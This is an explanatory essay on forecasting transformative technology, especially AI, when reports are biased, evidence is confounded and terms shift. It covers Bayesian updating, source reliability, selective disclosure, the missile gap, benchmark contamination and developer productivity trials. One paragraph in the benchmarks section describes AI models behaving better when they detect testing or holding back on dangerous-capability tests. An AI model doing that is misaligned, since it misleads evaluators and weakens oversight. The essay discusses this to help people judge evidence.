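# Forecasting transformative technology when information is unreliable and concepts shift

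## What a forecast needs and how its evidence can fail

Technology forecasting estimates what a technology will be able to do, when, and how it will change people's lives. Governments use these estimates to plan schooling, defence and regulation, and firms use them to decide what to build. Forecasts have a respectable record on small, frequent events, but they are much less reliable for technologies that may remake a society, as electricity and nuclear weapons did and as artificial intelligence (AI) may. Much of the information about such a technology comes from people with a commercial interest, and its effects are hard to separate from those of other changes happening at the same time. As the technology spreads, it can also change the meaning of the words used in the forecast.

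### Questions, scores and base rates

A forecast question is a question about the future that somebody can later mark true or false, or answer with a value. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores the forecasts of thousands of people, offers "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad one. A better one is what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Settling the answer is called resolving the question, and it follows rules that the question's writer sets in advance. One Metaculus question was whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate dropped below 5% before then, so the question resolved as No.

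Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check that they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event happened. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" does poorly on this check because states now seldom declare war and prefer "special military operations", so a clairvoyant could see all the fighting and still not know what to answer.

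Forecasters answer in probabilities, so one outcome reveals little about their skill. A dry day does not refute someone who gave rain a 70% chance. An observer can check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the days on which the forecaster gave rain a 70% chance, about 70% should be wet. This check takes many questions. If the true frequency is 70%, the share observed over n independent questions will typically differ from it by √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is about 14 percentage points for ten questions and just under 5 for a hundred. Ten questions are therefore too few to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 60% of the time, and a hundred are barely enough.

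Good calibration alone is also easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Platforms therefore score accuracy too, often with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Perfect foresight scores 0, and a constant 50% scores 0.25. For questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for its community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight.

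A forecast usually starts from the base rate, the share of past cases of the same kind in which the event happened. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives the example of a founder who announces that his start-up will be the next Google. The vast majority of start-ups end up nothing like Google, including those whose founders were sure of success, and his arguments have to overcome that low base rate. Which past cases are "of the same kind" is a matter of judgement. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, an essay by a practising forecaster, lists all start-ups, all new businesses and the start-ups of the founder's own friends as possible comparison groups, and these will give different base rates.

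An event that has never happened has no such share to look up, so forecasters sometimes fall back on how long people have been trying. Laplace's rule, which he applied to the sunrise, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year after n years of failure. If AI research began in 1956, the rule as of 2021 gave human-level AI a chance of about 1.5% in the following year and 18.5% by 2036. Karnofsky summarises a longer analysis that extended this idea to count researchers and computing power as well as years. Its best guess was 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%. These figures are a starting point, since they are five years old and by design exclude any evidence about how AI has progressed.

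### Moving the forecast with evidence

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, governs how far evidence should move a forecaster from the starting point. Its handiest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of Yes divided by the probability of No, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

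Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that machines will do half of programmers' work by 2030. (The numbers in this example are invented unless a source is cited.) An independent audit of several hundred firms then finds that machines already complete a third of their programming tasks. The forecaster judges that the probability of such a finding is 0.6 if the answer will be yes and 0.2 if it will be no. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the posterior odds are 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and the new probability is 0.75/1.75, or about 43%.

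People tend to overlook the 0.2, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is false. If a finding is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, the ratio is 1 and the forecast should not change, however well the finding fits the hypothesis.

### Why transformative technologies give so little feedback

A transformative technology is one whose effects reorganise much of economic, political or social life, rather than a single industry. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found four definitions of "transformative AI" in use, all of them vague. One required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without saying what would count as radical. They instead define transformative change as practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.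 Electricity is an example, because removing it today would very likely cost a catastrophic number of lives. Changes also differ in breadth and extremity. Electricity affected nearly every part of life. Nuclear weapons affected few parts directly, but they changed how great powers weigh any conflict with each other, which is enough to count as reorganising political life. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were broad and also so extreme that they changed long-run trends in human welfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone see no clear evidence that any single technology has done this by itself.

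The definition seems sound, but nobody can apply it with confidence until long after the fact, which makes forecasters' calibration hard to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, makes this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but they describe AI that matches people across most or all intellectual work. Its arrival would be a one-time event, and the researchers counted no resolved forecasts of it as of early 2026. Nobody therefore has a track record of forecasting AGI, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it.

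When an event is rare, forecasters who underestimate its probability can have the better record for decades. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives the example of a catastrophe with a true probability of 2% a year. Until it happens, people who forecast roughly 0% will have a better record than people who forecast 2%. The chance of thirty years without the catastrophe is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so the people who forecast 2% would more likely than not have the worse record for all thirty years.

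The largest attempt to get around this problem has produced little feedback so far. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute convened 169 people, some of them domain experts and some "superforecasters" with proven records, for a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all 38 of them short-term. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were equally accurate overall on those 38 questions, which had resolved by mid-2025. This result doesn't show which group to trust about 2050.

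The big questions may also never resolve cleanly. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates that forecasters conflate: when a capability first exists, when firms deploy it, and when society measurably changes. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* notes that longer horizons give the world more chances to change in ways that make a question stop making sense. For example, the news outlet whose reporting was supposed to settle the question may no longer exist.

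### An unreliable report

In the programmer example, suppose a company that sells a coding assistant announces that its product now does 60% of its customers' programming. The company wants this to be true, and it chose which customers to count. A forecaster might estimate a 0.9 probability that the company would publish a figure like that if the answer will turn out to be Yes, and 0.75 if it will turn out to be No. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the forecast rises only from 20% to 23%.

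A report can be unreliable even when nobody lies. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had experienced open-source developers work with and without AI tools. With the tools of early 2025, the developers were 19% slower but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have changed a great deal since, so the 19% figure is out of date. But a survey of those developers would have reported a speedup when they had in fact slowed down, even though no seller was involved. Sarma and colleagues also note that much of the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research is self-reported by researchers at the leading laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise the speedup. They add that the data that could check these reports (commit logs, internal productivity figures) belongs to the same laboratories.

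A better source fixes this fault. The independent audit had a likelihood ratio of 3, compared with 1.2 for the sales announcement, only because the audit was less likely to appear if the answer were No. To estimate that likelihood for a real source, especially one with reasons to distort the truth, a forecaster needs a model of how the source produces its reports.

### Confounded evidence

Now suppose that payroll records are completely accurate and show that firms hired far fewer programmers this year. Interest rates were also high this year. High rates make firms cut hiring, and they may also push firms towards any tool that promises to save on wages. Interest rates are then a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the association between the two misstates the effect. If a fall in hiring had probability 0.8 with the machines on course and 0.7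 without them, the ratio is about 1.14 and the forecast ends at 22%, however accurate the payroll records are.

Whether AI is reducing employment among young workers is still disputed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford, reported in 2025 that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% in relative terms since the release of generative AI in late 2022. *Looking for the Ladder*, from the American think tank EIG, accepts that these workers are struggling but argues that an exceptionally sharp tightening of monetary policy is the likelier cause. *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low*, from the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, likewise attributes most of the fall in developer vacancies to the end of near-zero interest rates. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates,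 and Timing*. They grant that interest rates affect employment overall but find that they poorly explain why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately.

The parties disagree about what would have happened to young programmers without AI, not about the data. Settling that requires a comparison, say with workers whose jobs are just as sensitive to interest rates but less exposed to AI. If programmers' hiring fell by 20% and the comparison group's by 15%, about 5 percentage points would be left for causes specific to programming. Finding a fair comparison group is most of the work in causal inference. The trend has also reversed. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site, software's share of job postings rose between January 2025 and June 2026 in most of the large economies it examined, except Germany and France. The rebound counts against reading the earlier fall as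 a steady move towards replacement, but it does not by itself prove the interest-rate explanation.

### Concept shift

The third problem remains after both fixes. Suppose that in 2024 a programmer spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 8 testing it and 8 working out with colleagues what to build. By 2030, machines do all the writing and testing. Her job title is still "programmer" and she still works 40 hours, including the 8 with colleagues, but she spends the other 32 instructing the machines, reading what they produce and sending it back. It is then unclear whether machines have done half of programmers' work.

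The answer is Yes if we use the 2024 task list, because machines do 32 of the 40 hours, or 80%. It is No if we use what programmers do in 2030, which is mostly supervision, because machines do very little of that. A count of people employed would also point to No, since the programmer has kept her job. Everyone agrees on the facts, but the technology has changed what the word covers, which is called concept shift.

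Neither an audit of her firm nor a comparison with a perfectly matched firm without the machines can settle what "programmers' work" means. Tetlock's clairvoyant could spot a false sales figure, and if she could also see the world in which the machines never came, she could remove the confounding. She would still have to ask what you meant by "programmers' work". Bayes' rule doesn't solve this problem either, because it updates the odds on a single hypothesis. If the 20% referred to the tasks of 2024 and the new evidence concerns the job as it stands in 2030, the product is not the odds of either hypothesis.

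Ordinary vagueness looks similar but is easier to fix. A user commenting on *Will the bureau of labor report that there were more computer programmers*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, pointed out that official US statistics separate "computer programmers" (about 0.14 million, with an 11% decline projected) from "software developers" (1.7 million, with 25% growth projected). The projection is for decline or growth depending on the label, but this ambiguity was there from the start, and a careful writer can remove it with an operational definition, a test or measurement that anyone can apply. Metaculus (2024) hosts a more definite question, about the worldwide number of full-time programmers in 2030 as a percentage of the number in 2024. In a copy from June 2026, the median of its 28 forecasters was 91%, with the middle half of the probability between 74% and 118%. This question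 is clearer, but it is about jobs, while the original question was about work.

Some question writers anticipate the shift. The writer of another Manifold question, about American software engineers, promises to keep counting people who start to call themselves "AI prompters". That covers a new name for the old job, but not an old name for a new job, which is our programmer's case. *Hurdles of using forecasting* suggests that such cases are common. Portable music players, for example, gave people a different way to hear music rather than automating the concert hall.

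Metaculus distinguishes between missing facts and failed terms. Since April 2023, it has marked a question Ambiguous when reality is unclear, for example because reports conflict, and Annulled when reality is clear but the question did not provide for it. Annulment is fair to the forecasters, who lose no points, but a minister who wanted to know about programmers still has no answer. Fixing the question, if that is possible, requires deciding what it was for.

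### Chance and values

A forecast can also miss when nothing is wrong with the evidence. Suppose the 43% was exactly right and the answer in 2030 is a plain No, which had a probability of 57%. Perhaps the outcome depended on a copyright ruling that could as easily have gone the other way. No source, comparison or definition would have removed that uncertainty in advance, and a forecaster who treated the miss as a fault would be changing a method that worked. Only a long run of forecasts can separate bad luck from bad judgement, and transformative technologies do not provide one.

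Disagreement about values is separate from the calculation. Two ministers may both accept 43%, yet one will fund retraining now while the other waits, because they differ over how much wasting the budget matters compared with leaving workers stranded. Sarma and colleagues similarly observe that a government official and a venture capitalist with the same forecast may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

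People's values often affect how they define what they are forecasting. A trade union tends to measure "programmers' work" by jobs and an investor by output, so each can sincerely believe that the other has misread the evidence. A simple way to check is to have both forecast the same number, such as how many people will be on programming payrolls in 2030. If their forecasts match and they still want different policies, more evidence about the technology will not resolve their disagreement.

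## How far an unreliable report should move a forecast

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, offer a simple model of how a source produces its reports. They had scientific instruments in mind, but the model also suits people and organisations, such as the company selling the coding assistant. It assumes that a source is either fully reliable or fully unreliable, and that the forecaster does not know which. A reliable source reports "yes" if the hypothesis is true and "no" if it is false. An unreliable source reports "yes" with a fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

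### One report

The model needs three numbers: the prior probability of the hypothesis (h), the probability that the source is reliable (r), and the probability that an unreliable source says "yes" (a). If the hypothesis is true, the chance of hearing "yes" is r + a(1 − r). If it is false, only an unreliable source would say "yes", so the chance is a(1 − r). Bayes' rule then gives

probability after a "yes" = h[r + a(1 − r)] / [hr + a(1 − r)]

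A forecaster might start with a prior of h = 0.2 for the hypothesis and an even chance that the source is reliable (r = 0.5). If an unreliable source would make the claim with probability a = 0.8 whether or not it is true, as a company that likes good news might, the report raises the probability of the hypothesis to (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.36. The report also lowers the probability that the source is reliable from 0.5 to hr / [hr + a(1 − r)] = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Trust falls because a reliable source would have made the claim only if it were true, which had a 20% chance, while an unreliable source had an 80% chance of making it.

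A "no" from the same company would have been much stronger evidence, because it would have been an admission against interest. In this example, an unreliable source says "no" only a fifth of the time, so the chance of a "no" is 0.1 if the hypothesis is true and 0.6 if it is false. A "no" would lower the forecast from 20% to 4% and raise trust in the company to 0.8.

In the programmer example, the forecaster put the probabilities of the announcement at 0.9 and 0.75. In the model, r is the difference between them, so the forecaster was assuming a 15% chance that the company was reliable and a value of about 0.88 for a. Anyone who thinks the resulting likelihood ratio of 1.2 is too low can say whether they would change r, a or both.

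Sources often report something that bears on the hypothesis without settling it. Bovens and Hartmann add a step for this, and with it a second favorable report can lower the forecast. Suppose a programming feat has a 30% chance of occurring if machines are on course to do half of programmers' work and a 5% chance if they are not. A company with r = 0.5 and a = 0.9 reports the feat, and the forecast rises from 20% to 24%. When the company reports a second, different feat that was equally unlikely, the forecast falls to 22%. Two real successes would be stronger evidence than one, but the second report also makes it more likely that the company would report successes whether or not they happened.

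Dividing sources into perfect and random ones is crude because it leaves out the source that is usually right and the liar, who is more likely to say "yes" when the truth is "no". Past reports now known to be true or false are the best basis for estimating r and a. Without those, a forecaster can only judge a source by how well it agrees with what the forecaster already believes, and a consistent liar who is trusted at the start can pass that test for a long time.

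### Second reports and copies

If a second source with the same r and a, but no connection to the first, also says "yes", the forecast rises from 36% to about 56%, because each independent "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. Trust in the first source also rises, from 0.2 to 0.31. It exceeds its original 0.5 only once five independent sources, including the first, have said "yes". People seem to reason roughly like this. When Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch gave participants reports of an unlikely hypothesis, the participants at first lowered their trust in the source, as the model predicts.

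If the first source makes a fresh observation and says "yes" again, the forecast reaches only 39%, because an unreliable source that said "yes" once will probably say it again. But two independent sources are not always better than one source reporting twice. If a source is unlikely to be reliable (r = 0.2) but would seldom say "yes" if unreliable (a = 0.2), "yes" reports from two such sources again give 56%, while two from the same source give 64%. A source that would rarely say "yes" by chance has said it twice, which is good evidence that it isn't answering by chance. Bovens and Hartmann prove that two sources are better whenever 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is less than 1. Companies talking about their own products will usually meet that condition, because their a is high.

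A copied report adds no new evidence, so if a newspaper reprints the company's announcement, the forecast should stay at 36%. A reader who saw the announcement in five places and treated them as five independent reports would wrongly reach 94%. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) formalizes this by counting "evidence roots", meaning distinct underlying observations. In its model, the correct probability depends on how many roots each source has and what they showed, however often people repeat them.

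### What silence reveals

The cases so far involve sources that report something, but companies can also withhold information, and everything they do publish may be true. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart on which one furnace has the lower lifetime cost. The customer might reasonably wonder what other charts the salesman chose not to show.

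Customers need not worry about companies withholding results if every company has measured its own tool, everyone knows that it has, and each can prove its result at no cost. Suppose ten such companies have coding tools that do 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a standard set of tasks. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 55%, so the companies at 60% and above would do better to publish. Buyers would then know that the silent ones were at 50% or below and assume 30%, so the companies at 40% and 50% would publish too. This continues until only the company at 10% has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unraveling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces the argument to Milgrom's 1981 work. Grossman reached the same result that year.

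Dye showed in 1985 that the argument can fail if buyers don't know whether a company has any evidence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) explains that a company with a bad result can then pass for one with no result. Suppose only half the companies have measured their tools. Buyers have to allow for the possibility that a silent company has no result to report, so the process stops early. Companies with results of 50% and above publish them, while those at 10% to 40% stay silent, and buyers estimate that silent companies are at about 46%.

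Suppose a forecaster gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true. A company's tool would do well on a certain test with probability 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false, and the company publishes only good results. If the forecaster knows that the company ran the test, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.7 and lowers the forecast to 7%. If there is only an even chance that the company ran the test, the forecast falls to 15%, and if the chance is one in ten, it falls only to 19%. Silence would become informative again if companies had to record each test in a public register before seeing the results, because forecasters would then know which tests were run.

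Uncertainty about how much evidence exists does similar damage. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a fund manager who shows investors only part of a trading record because the rest contains low returns. The investors cannot tell, and the manager cannot prove that a record is complete. Similarly, a company might publish three tests that its tool passed. If a useless tool passes each test 10% of the time, it would pass three out of three by luck once in a thousand times. But if the company ran twenty tests and published the best three, a useless tool would pass at least three about a third of the time.

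A source may also stay silent because its information is old or costly to certify. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) considers sources whose observations are exact but differ in age, and finds that full disclosure is impossible if certifying an observation has any cost. Sources with fresh observations certify them, while those with stale ones stay silent. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* finds that when evidence is dated, sources release bad news only once it is too old to lower anyone's view of the present. In a field that changes as quickly as AI, a company may therefore lose very little by frankly reporting last year's failures.

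### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

American intelligence on Soviet missiles went wrong in most of these ways at once, and later evidence made the errors unusually clear. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two satellites followed that autumn. American agencies soon raised their forecasts of Soviet missile numbers in their joint National Intelligence Estimates. According to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*, in December 1957 they expected up to ten prototype ICBMs by mid-1959. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later.

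In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, records that a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Khrushchev wanted to be feared and was trying to force the Western powers to give way over Berlin. He would very probably have made the claim whether or not it was true, so the claim should have moved the CIA's estimate only slightly.

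The agencies had better evidence from the Soviet test range, which they could monitor. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts expected 20 to 30 more test launches by the following July, but when it met again in August 1959 it learned of only 15. This shortfall was informative because the Americans would probably have seen any other launches. The panel concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, and the agencies dropped their earlier belief in a crash programme.

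Nobody could draw the same inference about deployed missiles. No agency had identified an operational launch site away from the test range, but none had searched more than a small part of the country. The February 1960 estimate therefore relied on assumptions about production, with one factory building missiles for its low figures and two for its high figures. The next estimate, Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, said later in 1960 that there was "no direct evidence" of the rate of production.

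The table compares the launcher forecasts with the actual numbers, which analysts established later. The February 1960 figures and the actual numbers come from Parkinson and Potter. The September 1961 figures come from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate published by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department.

| | Joint estimate, Feb 1960 | Air Force, Feb 1960 | Joint estimate, Sept 1961 | Air Force, Sept 1961 | Actual |
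|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (in September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The Air Force had a reason to prefer high numbers, since it was competing for money to build American missiles. Weapons and Warfare, a popular history site, accuses the armed services of using the scare to enlarge the Pentagon's budget and names the Air Force's intelligence chief as the worst offender. The order of the forecasts fits this charge. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961 as 200 from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and 50 from the Army and Navy, which wanted the money for other purposes.

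But self-interest explains the differences between the agencies better than it explains the size of the error. The Army and Navy, whose interests favored low estimates, still gave estimates more than twelve times too high. The State Department, which did not buy missiles, sided with the high figures for 1961. All the agencies could see that the Soviet Union was still testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and inferred that it meant to deploy the missile widely. Soviet leaders had instead decided to build only a few of these cumbersome rockets and wait for a better one. The agencies' agreement added little, because they were reasoning from the same few observations.

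More analysis of those observations would not have helped much either, because the CIA needed new ones. After a rough Senate hearing in January 1960, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, demanded to know what his staff were doing about the problem. Roland Inlow, who ran the agency's missile branch, replied that the equivalent of only 10 to 12 full-time analysts were working on Soviet ICBM deployment, and that doubling or tripling the effort would probably not speed up progress much in the next year or two.

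The new observations came in the summer of 1961, from successful flights of the Corona photographic satellite and from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West. According to another Weapons and Warfare article, they did not change the estimates at once, because they clashed sharply with expectations and nobody was yet sure of Penkovsky. The Bovens and Hartmann model would predict this delay, since an unlikely report, even a true one, at first reduces trust in its source.

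By September the joint estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The agencies now believed that they had good coverage of more than half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they knew of only five confirmed or possible complexes. Their failure to find more was now evidence against a large force. At eight launchers to a complex, 140 launchers would have needed about 18 complexes. If each had an even chance of being in a covered area, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been roughly 5%.

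The same intelligence left the estimate of shorter-range missiles, aimed mostly at Europe, at 250 to 300 launchers and made the agencies more confident of it, so they had not simply become less alarmed overall. Their revised forecast for mid-1963 also included the true figure. The Air Force lowered its numbers but continued to dissent, and its forecast for 1963 was still nearly three times the true figure.

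In a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the CIA concluded that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not caused it. That may be right, but the paper is weak evidence for it because the agency probably would not have circulated the opposite conclusion.

### Benchmarks and those who pay for them

Much of the public evidence about AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks used to compare systems. The companies that make those systems are often involved in the tests. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems assembled by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to problems in it. Even without training a model on the answers, a company that can see the problems can learn which of its methods suit them. Any resulting error raises OpenAI's scores, both in absolute terms and relative to rivals that have not seen the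 problems. Epoch AI is in the best position to check for this, by comparing OpenAI's scores on problems it has seen with its scores on equally hard problems it has not.

Meta's case was closer to Milgrom's furnace salesman. In April 2025 it entered a version of its Llama 4 model in a public ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation but released a different one to the public, so the ranking made the released model look better than it was. The error was short-lived because anyone could check it by entering the released model in the same ranking.

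Reporting only the best of several scores can inflate the result even if every entry is genuine. Suppose a company privately tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance alone typically shifts each score by 10 points. The best score will be about 15 points too high on average. Readers who see only that score cannot correct for this unless they know how many versions were tested.

Test questions can also leak into the text on which companies train their models, which is called contamination. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of it across widely used benchmarks. If a share c of the questions has leaked and the model gets all of those right, then

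observed score = c + (1 − c) × true score

If a model scores 60% on a test with 30% of its questions leaked, and it got all the leaked ones right, it would score about 43% on fresh questions. The company that trained the model can search its training data for the test questions. Outsiders usually can't, so they have to write new questions and see whether the score drops.

Faulty questions can push the score the other way. In 2026 auditors found flaws in FrontierMath and in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. If a test rejects correct solutions to a fifth of its tasks, even a perfect programmer will score only 80%, and a model that scores 60% may really be solving 75%. A score above 80% would then be suspicious, because the model has produced the particular answers that the faulty tests wanted, perhaps from memory. A flawed benchmark can therefore understate an honest model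 and overstate a contaminated one, and nobody can tell the net direction without examining the questions. (A score can also depend on the rule used to mark it, which is a separate problem.)

Publishing benchmark questions lets anyone audit them but also risks leaks. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks that add new questions every month, tests that generate questions as they run, and private sets under strict access controls. They also recommend that sustained work on these methods take place outside the leading laboratories. With a private set, readers have to trust whoever keeps it, so it is reasonable to ask who funds the keeper.

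Test results can also mislead when a model can tell that it is being tested. If it behaves better under test than in ordinary use, a safety test will be too reassuring, and if it holds back on a test of dangerous abilities, the measured ability will be too low. Both errors make the model look safer than it is, so a reassuring result should move a forecaster less than a worrying one. The laboratory can check for these errors by comparing the model's behaviour under test with its behaviour in real use, but outside evaluators can do so only if the laboratory gives them access to its records of real use.

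### Laboratories' figures for their own research

AI laboratories also publish figures for how much of their research AI now does. These matter more than most benchmark scores, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring forward everything else people are trying to forecast. They are also harder to check than, for example, scores on mathematics problems with known answers, because the share of a research project that AI "did" depends on how somebody at the laboratory divides up the work.

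Laboratories have an incentive to emphasise the speedup, which makes *a* high, so the likely error is upwards. But Sarma and colleagues note that laboratories may also hesitate to develop or share such measurements because of competition and the possible consequences for regulation and reputation. A laboratory's silence is therefore weak evidence that its AI contributes little, since it may have measured nothing or may have found a large contribution and withheld the result to avoid regulators' attention.

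Readers may misinterpret even an accurate figure. Sarma and colleagues point out that automating more research work does not guarantee faster results. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory might need the extra automation just to keep up its current pace. An outside auditor would need to see both how much of the work is automated and how quickly the laboratory's results improve. Sarma and colleagues suggest a trusted consortium through which laboratories could share internal data with regulators or independent evaluators. Without such an arrangement, these figures resemble the Soviet production claims of 1959, except that satellite photographs cannot be used to check them.

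### Forecasters as sources

Forecasts are reports too, so we can ask how much they depend on the facts. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, and the experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. If people say "in about twenty years" in any decade, they are almost as likely to say it when AI is far off as when it is near, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Most of these predictions predate the methods behind current AI, but they are still a good reason to ask what a forecaster would have said ten years earlier.

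More recent errors have been in the opposite direction. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Adjusting such experts' forecasts towards faster progress seems right for benchmark scores, but less clearly right for jobs or economic growth, where the same experts may have a different bias or none. Contamination may also have inflated some of the scores that made the experts look too cautious. Results on new private questions would show how much the experts had really underestimated progress.

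There is little evidence on how accurate longer-range forecasts are. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. It also cites a later study of slow-moving political variables, in which experts achieved a Brier score of 0.07 (0 is perfect) over 25 years. That score alone doesn't establish skill, because if the events happened 8% of the time, someone who answered 8% to every question would also score about 0.07.

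Organisers also influence the answer by choosing the forecasters. The essay's author belongs to Samotsvety, a group of successful short-term forecasters who are relatively bullish about transformative change from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute picked more bearish forecasters for its tournament. Readers cannot tell from the two groups' short-term records which group to believe.

Forecasters who agree may be relying on the same evidence. Sarma and colleagues observe that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. In one large survey series, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. The methods differ, but the people using them read many of the same benchmark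 results and laboratory announcements. To the extent that the same announcement moved both a survey and a market, a forecaster who has already counted the announcement should not count those shifts as further evidence.

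## Separating a technology's effects from other causes

Forecasters can misjudge a technology's effects even when their sources are honest and their records are accurate. In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the economist Anders Humlum points to a study of more than 21,000 American firms. Those that invested most in AI increased their entry-level headcount by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. AI may have created work for beginners, but fast-growing firms have more money for AI subscriptions and more vacancies, and they might have hired just as many people without AI.

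### Confounding and selection bias

The effect of AI on a firm's headcount is the difference between its headcount with AI and the headcount the same firm would have had without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare adopters with other firms. What they see is

observed difference = effect on adopters + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose firms that adopted AI grew by 12%, but would have grown by 9% without it, while other firms grew by 2%. (These figures are invented.) AI caused 3 points of the 10-point difference between the two groups. The other 7 come from confounding, because whatever would have made the adopters grow faster anyway also made them more likely to buy AI.

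Selection bias arises when the cases researchers observe differ from the ones they want to know about in a way that is related to the outcome. If AI drives some firms out of business, a survey of surviving firms will miss the jobs lost at the firms that closed. Adjusting for every confounder would not fix this, because the survey would still have no data on the closed firms.

### Randomised trials

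A randomised trial removes confounding by letting chance decide who gets the technology. Without the technology, the two groups would have had the same results, apart from chance differences. This works only if people stick to their assignment and stay in the trial, nobody's results depend on what someone else got, and the researchers measure both groups in the same way. Even then, the result applies only to the people and tasks in the trial. A trial with a few dozen programmers also can't show what happens to programmers' wages once every firm has the technology.

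*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial in which experienced developers were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The trial shows both the strengths and the limits of randomization. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with two of Anthropic's Claude models.

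Developers in a trial by Becker and colleagues expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took longer when they were allowed to use it. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers could ignore the tools whenever they expected no benefit, so the trial measured the effect of having AI available, and they must have misjudged when it would help. Becker and colleagues warned against extending the result to other settings or later models.

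METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

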